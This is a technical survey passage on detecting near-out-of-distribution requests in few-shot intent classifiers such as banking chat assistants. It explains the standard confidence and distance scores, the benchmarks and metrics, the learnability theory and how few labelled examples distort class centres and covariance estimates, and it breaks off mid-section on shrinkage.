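# Near-Out-of-Distribution Detection with Few Labelled Examples per Class

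## Near-out-of-distribution inputs and how their detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of a classifier's classes. Much of the research on text concerns customer service. For example, a bank's chat assistant has a fixed list of *intents*, the requests it can handle, such as changing a PIN or explaining a fee. It must match each message to the right intent or refuse it, either by sending a fallback reply or by transferring the customer to a person. Customers don't know what is on the list, so they routinely send messages that match none of the intents.

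Some of those messages closely resemble the ones the assistant handles. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) built a test set around such cases, BANKING77-OOS ("OOS" for out-of-scope, the usual term for OOD in dialogue research). They took a collection of banking messages with 77 intents and withheld 27 of them, including "compromised_card" and "lost_or_stolen_card". The other 50 stayed known, and several of those are also about cards. One covers linking an existing card to the account, and Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) give this sample message for it in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*: "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" A customer reporting a stolen card will use many of the same words. If the assistant fails to reject that report as out-of-scope, the customer may get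 instructions for linking the stolen card.

### Near and far, semantic and covariate

An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it belongs to one of the known classes and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it belongs to none. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, divide OOD inputs by domain. *Near-OOD* inputs come from the same domain as the known classes, such as a question about an account balance when the known classes cover only transfers. *Far-OOD* inputs come from another domain, such as a question about television. Zhang and colleagues call these two groups "ID-OOS" and "OOD-OOS". Their labels can be confusing because "ID" there means *in-domain*, so an "ID-OOS" message is not in-distribution.

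*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ can change. Under *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes but the set of labels stays the same, as when customers make a familiar request in slang or with typing errors. Under *semantic shift*, new classes appear, which changes both $P(Y)$ and $P(X)$. OOD detection is about semantic shift. A covariate-shifted input of a known class therefore counts as ID, as *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, explains, because the classifier should still get it right. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) classes the separate problem of handling odd phrasings as domain generalisation.

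Near-OOD is then semantic shift with little or no covariate shift, while far-OOD has a lot of both. This is the main reason near-OOD is harder to detect. A detector can often spot a far-OOD message by its vocabulary or style alone. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes near-OOD inputs as sharing their surface form with in-distribution inputs and differing only in fine-grained meaning.

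Researchers differ on where near-OOD ends and far-OOD begins. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of rejection gates for language-model services, counts banking messages as "near-domain" when the known intents are about travel. Under Liu, Zhan and colleagues' definition, that is a change of domain and therefore far-OOD. A "near-OOD" result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classes were treated as known and which as out-of-distribution.

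### Why a classifier needs a way to refuse

A standard classifier with $K$ known classes turns an input $x$ into an *embedding*, a vector $h$ that represents it, and from $h$ computes one number $f_i(x)$ per class, the *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". For the stolen-card report, the classifier has to divide the probability among 50 wrong classes, and one of them gets the largest share. That share can be large, because the exponential magnifies modest differences between logits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%.

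The usual remedy is a confidence score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. The system outputs the predicted class if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and otherwise refuses. Methods for setting $\lambda$ vary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) sets it so that a high share of ID data, typically 95%, is accepted, which requires no OOD data. Zhang and colleagues instead choose the value that maximises in-scope accuracy plus OOD recall on a development set, so their detector is tuned on OOD examples even though the classifier never trains on any. Li and colleagues use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from the scores of $M$ held-out ID messages and bounds the chance of refusing an ID message by $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$. With 100 calibration messages and a target $\varepsilon$ of 5%, the bound is about 6%. The bound holds only if future ID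 messages resemble the calibration messages, and it does not limit how many OOD messages the system accepts.

Another method adds an extra output to the classifier for "none of these", which makes it a *K+1 classifier*. This requires collecting OOD examples for training. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, compared this method with a plain threshold, using the language model BERT and 150 known intents. The extra class detected 40.3% of OOD test messages when trained with 100 OOD messages. The threshold detected 52.3%, and accuracy on the known intents was about 96% with either method. With 250 OOD training messages, the extra class detected 59.2%.

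### Four standard scores

Four scores recur throughout the literature. The versions below all follow the convention that a high value means "known"; some papers flip the sign.

**Maximum softmax probability** (MSP) is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p_i(x)$$

It works to the extent that the classifier spreads its probability over several classes when an input fits none of them.

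**Energy** comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With the temperature parameter set to 1, the score (strictly, the negative energy) is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energy score relies on training having raised the overall level of the logits for ID inputs but not for others. MSP discards that level. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −3, with a maximum above 0.999, but their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu, Owens and colleagues show an ID image and an OOD image with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

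**Mahalanobis distance** ignores the logits and works on embeddings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together, and then take the distance to the closest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

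The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for less in directions where embeddings vary a lot. This assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues ran a normality test on the embeddings of an image classifier, and the classes failed it.

**Cosine or nearest-neighbour similarity** compares the input with individual stored examples. In the version that Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) describe in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, the score is the highest cosine similarity to any stored ID example $h_i$:

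$$S_{\cos}(x) = \max_i \, \cos(h, h_i)$$

Sun and colleagues scale all embeddings to length one and use the negative distance to the $k$-th nearest training example as the score. Squared distance between unit vectors equals $2 - 2\cos$, so for $k=1$ this score ranks inputs in the same order as the highest cosine similarity, provided both use the same stored examples. The method needs OOD inputs to lie relatively far from ID ones, which near-OOD inputs, more or less by definition, may not. It doesn't assume that the embeddings form a cloud of any particular shape. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ and $k=200$ in their image experiments. With five examples per class, the 50 nearest neighbours of any input come from at least ten classes, so these values are too large.

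Newer methods often recombine the same parts. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) splits each intent into two clusters, gives each cluster a radius based on the spread of its training examples, and accepts a message if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster. This is a simplified Mahalanobis distance with a separate threshold per cluster.

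### Models, and what counts as a shot

The embeddings come from two kinds of model. *Encoders* such as BERT and RoBERTa are comparatively small pre-trained models that turn a text into a vector for a classifier. *Large language models* (LLMs) such as LLaMA or GPT-4o generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM has no separate output for each intent, so the four scores need adapting. Liu, Zhan and colleagues use the embedding of the last token to represent the message. For MSP and energy, they use the logit of the first token of each class name, renaming classes whose names begin the same way.

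Researchers can use either kind of model *frozen*, leaving its weights unchanged and using only its embeddings, or *fine-tuned*, after training it further on labelled examples. The choice matters a good deal for ordinary classification. With ten examples per intent on banking messages, Casanueva and colleagues got 67.6% accuracy from frozen BERT and 83.4% from fine-tuned BERT. LLMs offer a third option, which is to *prompt* the model with instructions and read its answer. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) presents each intent to GPT-4o as a tool it can call, adds a tool named "fallback", and requires the model to choose one. This set-up has no score or threshold to adjust, so developers who want more refusals have to reword the prompt.

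A *shot* is one labelled example per class, so a 5-shot system for 50 intents uses 250 labelled messages. Shots are training data for a fine-tuned model and examples included in the prompt for a prompted one, where "zero-shot" means the prompt gives only the intent names. "Few-shot" has no strict upper limit. Sali and Toraman use it for prompts with 10 or 45 examples per intent, and Casanueva and colleagues use it for up to 30.

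### CLINC150 and BANKING77

Most of the evidence comes from two English datasets. Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 by paying crowd workers to write requests to an imagined assistant. It has 22,500 messages covering 150 intents, 15 in each of 10 domains such as travel, banking and kitchen. Each intent has 100 messages for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The dataset also has 1,200 OOD messages, 1,000 of them for testing. Some came from workers' mistakes, and others from prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the messages from prompts meant to produce OOD queries were actually out of scope.

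BANKING77, from Casanueva and colleagues, has 13,083 customer-service messages covering 77 banking intents. The intents are fine-grained and some partly overlap. For example, top-ups that failed and top-ups that went through but were then reversed are separate classes. The dataset includes no OOD messages.

Neither dataset comes with near-OOD data. CLINC150's own OOD messages are mostly far from any single domain. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found 4 related to banking and none to credit cards. Researchers therefore make near-OOD data by holding out some intents from training and using their messages as OOD inputs at test time. Liu, Zhan and colleagues hold out half the intents of one CLINC150 domain, and Sali and Toraman hold out half of all the intents in a dataset. Zhang and colleagues picked held-out intents for CLINC150 that resemble the remaining ones, but drew the 27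 held-out intents for BANKING77 at random. Xu and colleagues describe such splits by the *known intent ratio*, the share of intents kept in training.

The procedure takes little work and requires no extra labelling. However, the "unknown" requests all come from well-defined, named categories that a dataset designer had already thought of.

### Metrics

Two common metrics use the detector's scores and don't require choosing a threshold. *AUROC* is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *FAR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, so lower is better. It is also called FPR95 or FPR@95, but the roles of ID and OOD inputs are sometimes reversed. Li and colleagues, for example, report FPR@95 but discuss it as the share of valid messages lost at high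 OOD recall, which can have a very different value for the same detector.

The other metrics describe a system at a fixed threshold, and they are the only ones that can be computed for a prompted model that returns just a label. *OOD recall* is the share of OOD inputs that the system refuses. *OOD precision* is the share of refusals that are correct, and *OOD F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$. Papers also report either accuracy on ID messages, where a wrongful refusal counts as an error, or an F1 averaged over the known intents. Larson and colleagues prioritize recall over precision, arguing that a missed OOD message gets a completely wrong response, while a wrongful refusal only makes the customer try again.

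How much the wrongful refusals matter depends on their number, which depends on the traffic. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 messages, of which 5% are OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of ID messages and 20% of OOD ones.

| | Accepted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID messages | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| OOD messages | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Although OOD recall is 80% and FAR@95 is 0.20, the detector refuses 475 customers with valid requests, and only 400 of its 875 refusals, about 46%, are correct. Accuracy is not useful for judging it, because the detector makes the correct accept-or-refuse decision 94.25% of the time, while a system that never refused anything would be correct 95% of the time.

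AUROC, FAR@95 and OOD recall don't depend on the share of OOD messages. Precision and F1 do, heavily, and test sets contain far more OOD messages than the 5% in this example. BANKING77-OOS has 2,000 ID test messages and 1,080 near-OOD ones (plus 1,000 far-OOD). This is how the same hypothetical detector would fare with different mixtures:

| Test mixture | OOD share | OOD precision | OOD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
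| The example above | 5% | 46% | 0.58 |
| CLINC150 with its own OOD messages | 18% | 78% | 0.79 |
| BANKING77-OOS, near-OOD only | 35% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Half of all intents held out | 50% | 94% | 0.86 |

The detector is the same in every row. The same arithmetic affects comparisons within a single paper. Xu and colleagues find that the OOD F1 of every method they test falls as the known intent ratio rises, which they attribute to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. That may well explain part of the fall, but a higher ratio also leaves fewer OOD messages in the test set. If every intent has the same number of test messages, the F1 of the detector above would fall from 0.88 with a quarter of the intents known to 0.82 with three quarters known, even if it distinguished known from unknown requests equally well in both cases.

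## Theory: why inputs close to the known classes are hard to separate

### Overlapping scores

A detector that compares a score with a threshold makes mistakes wherever the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap. A simple model shows how many. Suppose both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the ID mean lies $d$ standard deviations above the OOD mean. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{FAR@95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

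where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random scores, and their difference has $\sqrt{2}$ times the spread of either one. The 1.645 appears because a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies 1.645 standard deviations below their mean.

| $d$ | AUROC | FAR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
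| 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

With $d=1$, the detector ranks three out of four ID-OOD pairs correctly, but it accepts 74% of OOD inputs when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs (FAR@95). FAR@95 is still more than a third at an AUROC of 0.92, which would look respectable in most papers. Reducing it to 5% requires an AUROC of 0.99. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With $d=1$, a threshold halfway between the means accepts 31% of OOD inputs and rejects 31% of ID inputs.

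Some of this overlap comes from ambiguous messages. A customer who writes "I have a problem with my card" may want to link it or may have just had it stolen, and no model can determine which from those words. In other cases, the message contains the information needed to separate the two, but the model's score doesn't reflect it. Better models can reduce only this second kind of overlap.

### What an algorithm can learn from known classes alone

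Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine whether an algorithm trained only on ID data can come with a guarantee. Their basic object is a test situation $D$: an ID distribution and an OOD distribution, mixed in some proportion. An algorithm $A$ receives $n$ labelled ID examples $S$ and returns a classifier $A(S)$ from a set $H$ of possible classifiers. The risk $R_D(h)$ is the expected loss of classifier $h$ on the mixture, including both missed OOD inputs and mistakes on ID inputs. OOD detection is *learnable* over a collection of situations if a single algorithm satisfies

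$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every situation in the collection, with $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. The comparison is with the best classifier in $H$, which may itself be bad.

Fang and colleagues prove that, under two fairly weak conditions, detection is not learnable if the ID and OOD distributions overlap in some situation in the collection, meaning that both can produce some of the same inputs. First, the collection must allow any proportion of OOD inputs. Second, $H$ must be able to get arbitrarily close to zero error on the ID inputs alone and on the OOD inputs alone. A classifier that refuses every input meets the OOD requirement.

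The difficulty comes from not knowing what proportion of inputs are OOD. With the normal scores above and $d=1$, the threshold halfway between the two means makes the fewest errors if half of all inputs are OOD. If 5% are OOD, the best threshold is so low that it accepts 99% of OOD inputs, and if 95% are OOD, the best threshold rejects 99% of ID inputs. The training data contain no OOD inputs, so they give no information about this proportion. However many examples the algorithm gets, it must produce a single rule, and that rule will be far from the best for some proportions.

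Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. Two OOD distributions can overlap the ID data in different places, and then the ranking that is best against one is not the best against the other.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, if $H$ is unrestricted. A finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many situations, including ones where the OOD inputs lie in the gaps between the examples. A detector that covers all of these situations must reject so many inputs that it also rejects ID ones. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no learning rule can keep its expected error below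 $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every non-overlapping situation. For $\alpha = 5\%$, this bound is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% error from accepting every input.

The positive results need extra structure. Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. Then a ball of radius $\tau$ around any training example contains no OOD inputs, and with enough examples these balls cover nearly all of the ID data. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD detection by this distance condition, and note that a nearest-neighbour detector then works if the input space is bounded and the ID classes are learnable. They say that near-OOD detection may not be learnable, but leave the question open.

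Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer this question. They no longer require a gap between the two distributions, but still assume that they don't overlap and that one of them has a density that can't change too abruptly (a Hölder condition). If the OOD density is smooth, it must fall towards zero near the ID region, so few OOD inputs lie right next to that region and small balls around the training examples work again. In general, though, the guarantee is *non-uniform*, meaning that the number of examples needed depends on the unknown distribution and can't be known in advance. A uniform bound exists if the ID data fit within a region of known size.

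The impossibility theorems don't show that detection must fail in a real assistant. They concern success across a whole collection of situations, some of them contrived, whereas a bank's assistant handles one stream of traffic. They also set no minimum on the size of the errors, and an overlap affecting one message in a million satisfies the definition. The guarantees are also hard to apply, because they describe what happens as $n$ grows, and a 5-shot system has a small, fixed $n$. The theory does imply that no detector trained only on known intents is best against every kind of unknown request, so a good result on one set of held-out intents is weak evidence about another set.

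### Features that training discards

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show how a model can fail to retain the information needed to detect a new class. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Although people can easily tell dogs from cats, training had not required the model to do so, because features shared by cats and dogs were enough to rule out airplanes and trucks.

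The same can happen with the stolen card. If "link my card" is the only known intent about recovering or replacing a missing card, a classifier can recognise it from the general topic, without representing whether the customer found the card or a thief has it.

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove an idealised version of this. They model training as minimising

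$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where $z$ is the embedding, $y$ is whatever the training asks the model to predict, and the mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second rewards keeping what helps the prediction. Now suppose the input has two independent parts, and $y$ depends on only one. Keeping anything about the other part raises the penalty and earns no reward, so the optimal embedding contains no information about it.

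*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to classifiers trained on a single domain, such as one kind of medical image. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help with the diagnosis, so training discards that information. This makes even far-OOD inputs hard to detect. In the paper's experiments, a fine-tuned image model wrongly accepted 38.9% of out-of-domain inputs and 61.8% of same-domain OOD inputs at the 95% threshold. Frozen pre-trained features retain plenty of information about the domain but too little about the fine distinctions within it, so a nearest-neighbour detector using them accepted only 0.9% of the out-of-domain inputs but 79.7% of the same-domain OOD inputs.

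The proofs overstate the loss, because real training doesn't compress this completely, as Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge, and the feature that marks an unseen class is rarely independent of everything the known classes require. Ordinary deep classifiers still show a related effect called *neural collapse*, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes. After long enough training, the embeddings of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the points for $K$ classes span only $K-1$ dimensions. With three classes that is a plane, which leaves little room for a dog's embedding to be anything but a mixture of those for airplane, cat and truck. With 50 banking intents there are 49 dimensions, so the restriction is less severe.

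To measure how much information survives in the embeddings, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear "oracle" on embeddings of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the known ImageNet classes from the classes of a difficult OOD set. They call the gap between its AUROC and a perfect score irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear oracle might do better. Larger models with more pre-training reduced the gap only slowly, and it was still above 5% for the largest model they tested.

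### When labels help

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, find that labels help OOD detection, particularly for near-OOD inputs, even if training on them discards features. They represent the ID data as a graph. Without labels, two images have a strong link if they are likely to be altered versions (crops, blurs) of the same original. Labels add links between images of the same class. The embeddings come from the leading eigenvectors of the graph's link matrix, and OOD images get their positions from their similarity to the ID images. They derive a lower bound on how much the labels reduce the error of a linear classifier separating ID from OOD. The bound grows as the links between OOD and ID data become stronger, so labels help most in the near-OOD case.

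The paper gives an example with cat breeds. Without labels, a model may group Ragdoll and Sphynx cats with the unseen Scottish Fold. Training with labels separates the two known breeds, and the features that separate them also help distinguish the Scottish Fold. Labels add little for detecting a dog, which is already far from all three breeds without them.

Their experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, as ID data. The detector was a linear classifier trained on examples of the OOD data. Labels raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 on the near-OOD set CIFAR-10, but made practically no difference on photographs of house numbers, where AUROC was already above 0.999. When the classifier was trained on unrelated images instead of examples of the OOD data, labels raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 0.123, but only to 0.68.

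The bound compares having labels with having none. A detector trained on OOD examples shows what information the embedding contains, which may be more than an ordinary score captures. Even so, FAR@95 in the favourable case was 58% with labels. The normal model above predicts 46% for an AUROC of 0.89, so real scores can be worse than the model predicts.

This is compatible with the cat-and-dog result. Detection depends on whether the unseen class differs from the known classes in the same ways that they differ from each other. Labels for several cat breeds teach a model about fur and faces, which helps with a new breed, but labels for cats and trucks don't. An assistant with many fine-grained banking intents is closer to the cat-breed case, but a new request can still depend on a distinction that wasn't needed to separate the known intents.

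### Confidence and distance are not novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues conclude more broadly that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. MSP and the other logit-based scores measure uncertainty about *which known class* fits, and distance scores measure how unusual an embedding is, but neither quantity is the probability that the input belongs to no known class.

A classifier can be unsure about in-distribution inputs and confident about inputs it was never trained to recognise. For example, some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, so the model is rightly unsure about them. Confidence scores separated these images from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, logit-based scores also wrongly accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average at the 95% threshold.

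Their language example is less convincing. A model trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepted over 95% of examples from a similar dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and accepting the examples is arguably correct. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, is a better example of the problem. The model accepted over 92% of QNLI examples.

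Modelling the ID data directly doesn't avoid the objection. A density model estimates $p(x)$, how probable an input is among ID data, whereas the probability of being OOD depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. Li, Lu and colleagues give an example in which the true ID density detects OOD inputs less well than a badly wrong model. The ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because $-2$ and $+2$ get the same score. A model with its mean far below zero reaches 0.92, the best possible, because it assigns higher density to lower values.

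A K+1 classifier does address the right question, but it needs suitable OOD examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "none of these" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Such a classifier is therefore most likely to miss near-OOD inputs, unless its OOD training examples are near-OOD too.

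The objection shows that these scores come with no guarantee, but they may still work in practice, because a score that measures the wrong quantity can correlate well with the right one. How well it correlates depends on the classes involved and has to be measured.

### Why shared directions swamp the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance has a more specific weakness, which Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) analyse in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Rewriting the distance along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix turns it into a sum over the $D$ dimensions of the embedding:

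$$\text{MD}(h) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $l_j$ is how far the embedding lies from the class mean in direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. After dividing by $\lambda_j$, each direction adds about 1 to the distance of a typical ID input, whether or not that direction is related to the classes.

Suppose an embedding has 768 dimensions, as in the standard version of BERT, and an OOD input differs from the nearest class in only one, by five standard deviations. If the dimensions are independent and normal, that dimension alone separates such inputs from ID inputs with an AUROC above 0.999. Summing the squared deviations over all dimensions lowers the AUROC to about 0.67, because the difference adds only 25 to a total that averages 768 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of about 39.

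Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a trained image model, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, OOD images were clearly further from the class means than ID images were. In the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance, ID and OOD images were about equally far from the means.

Their remedy is to subtract a second distance, measured to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

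$$\text{RMD}_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) \;-\; (h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

The score of this *relative Mahalanobis distance* is $S_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \max_c \, -\text{RMD}_c(h)$. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical, so their terms nearly cancel. Where the class means differ, the overall Gaussian is much wider than any single class, so its term subtracts little. The score is in effect a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and a general background. This is closer to the ratio Li, Lu and colleagues ask for, although the background is estimated from ID data and only stands in for the unknown OOD distribution.

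| ID and OOD data | Model | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | image model trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CLINC150 and its own OOD messages | frozen BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC150 and its own OOD messages | fine-tuned BERT | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The gain on frozen BERT is large, but it disappears after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the directions that don't distinguish the classes. If so, the same process that removes the difference between cats and dogs helps here. Ren and colleagues class CLINC150 as a near-OOD benchmark, but few of its OOD messages come from the same domain as any particular intent, so the 0.98 is weak evidence about the stolen-card example.

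The subtraction can also hide an unseen class. If the class stands out in a direction where all the known classes agree, the shift adds about the same amount to both distances and cancels. For example, if no known intent depends on whether a card was stolen, the relative distance may remove the signal that would have marked a stolen-card report as OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the method has only ID data for deciding which directions matter. In their ImageNet tests, it brought negligible gains or small losses on every model except the ResNets, an older type of image network. Using OOD data to choose the directions improved the plain distance by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others.

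### Consequences are not in the embedding

Even a perfect estimate of the probability that a message is OOD doesn't show which mistakes are dangerous. Suppose a message has a 20% chance of being OOD, and refusing a valid request carries a loss of 1 unit. If the unsupported request would be for a different card design, and mishandling it carries a loss of 2, accepting the message has an expected loss of 0.4 and refusing it 0.8, so the assistant should accept. If it would be a report of a stolen card, and mishandling it carries a loss of 500, accepting has an expected loss of 100, so the assistant should refuse. Yet the two messages can lie at the same distance from the known intents and receive the same score.

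Whether a message is safety-relevant depends on what would happen if the assistant misclassified it, which depends partly on facts that aren't in the message, such as whether a thief is already using the card. An embedding may well reflect some of the words that tend to go with urgency, but a distance between embeddings gives those words no special weight. Developers also can't count on the embedding to preserve them. Yang, Yu and Desell cite a theorem that if a representation has lost information about the input, there is some label that can no longer be predicted from it. People who know how harmful each mistake would be have to supply that information separately, for instance by listing the dangerous requests and giving each its own class, even if the assistant's only response is to call a human.

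## Theory: how few examples distort class boundaries and thresholds

The theorems above mostly describe what happens as the number of examples grows. With only a few examples, a detector also has to rely on poor estimates of each class's centre, the spread of messages around it, and the score below which the detector should refuse a message. The running example is a small assistant with seven intents, five labelled messages per intent (35 in total), and an encoder that produces 768-dimensional embeddings.

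### Class centres

The Mahalanobis distance starts from the mean embedding of each class. Suppose the $k$ examples of a class are random draws from all messages with that intent, which have true mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The expected squared error of the estimated mean $\hat\mu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{\mu}-\mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{k}$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances in all dimensions, which equals the average squared distance between a message and the true centre. The estimated centre is therefore off by about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of a typical message's distance from the true centre, or 100% with one example, 45% with five and 32% with ten.

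The 45% covers all directions together. In any one direction, the error has a standard deviation 0.45 times that of the class. If stolen-card reports differ from "link my card" by two standard deviations in one direction, a 5-shot detector will typically place them between 1.55 and 2.45 away. This error noticeably affects how many of the reports it catches, but hardly matters for television questions ten standard deviations away.

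Each example also pulls the estimated centre towards itself, so the labelled examples look more typical than they are. Their average squared distance to the estimated centre is $(1-1/k)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, while for new messages of the same class it is $(1+1/k)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. The average for new messages is 50% higher with five examples per class and 22% higher with ten.

The factor $1+1/k$ also appears in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (Cao, Law and Fidler, 2019), which derives a lower bound on the accuracy of prototypical networks. These networks assign each input to the class with the nearest mean. The factor falls from 2 with one example per class to 1.2 with five and never goes below 1, so the first few examples bring most of the gain. The bound applies to classifying inputs among known classes, not to rejecting inputs from unknown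 ones.

All of this assumes that the examples are drawn at random from customers' messages. A developer who makes up five examples may well phrase them similarly, and adding more of the same kind won't correct that.

### Covariance

Estimating the spread is harder. With five examples per class, subtracting the class mean makes the deviations add up to zero, so they span at most four directions. Seven classes therefore give a pooled within-class covariance matrix of rank at most 28, which leaves at least 740 of the 768 directions with an estimated variance of zero. Even CLINC150's 150 intents yield at most 600 directions.

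The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, which is impossible where the variance is zero. The usual workaround, the pseudoinverse, skips those directions, so a message can differ from a known class in any of the 740 skipped directions without increasing its distance. On average, a deviation in a random direction has only 28/768, or 3.6%, of its squared length in the 28 directions that remain.

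Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per intent from ROSTD, a dataset of requests to an assistant, and then varied only the number of messages used to estimate the covariance. Increasing that number from 60 to about 30,000 raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.989 and cut FAR@95 from 75% to 5%. The few-shot model's embeddings could therefore separate known from unknown requests, and the poor results with 60 messages came from the covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 messages, presumably because fine-tuned embeddings have 768 dimensions but vary mainly in far fewer directions.

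Nobody with a 5-shot system has 30,000 spare messages. *Shrinkage* instead blends the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

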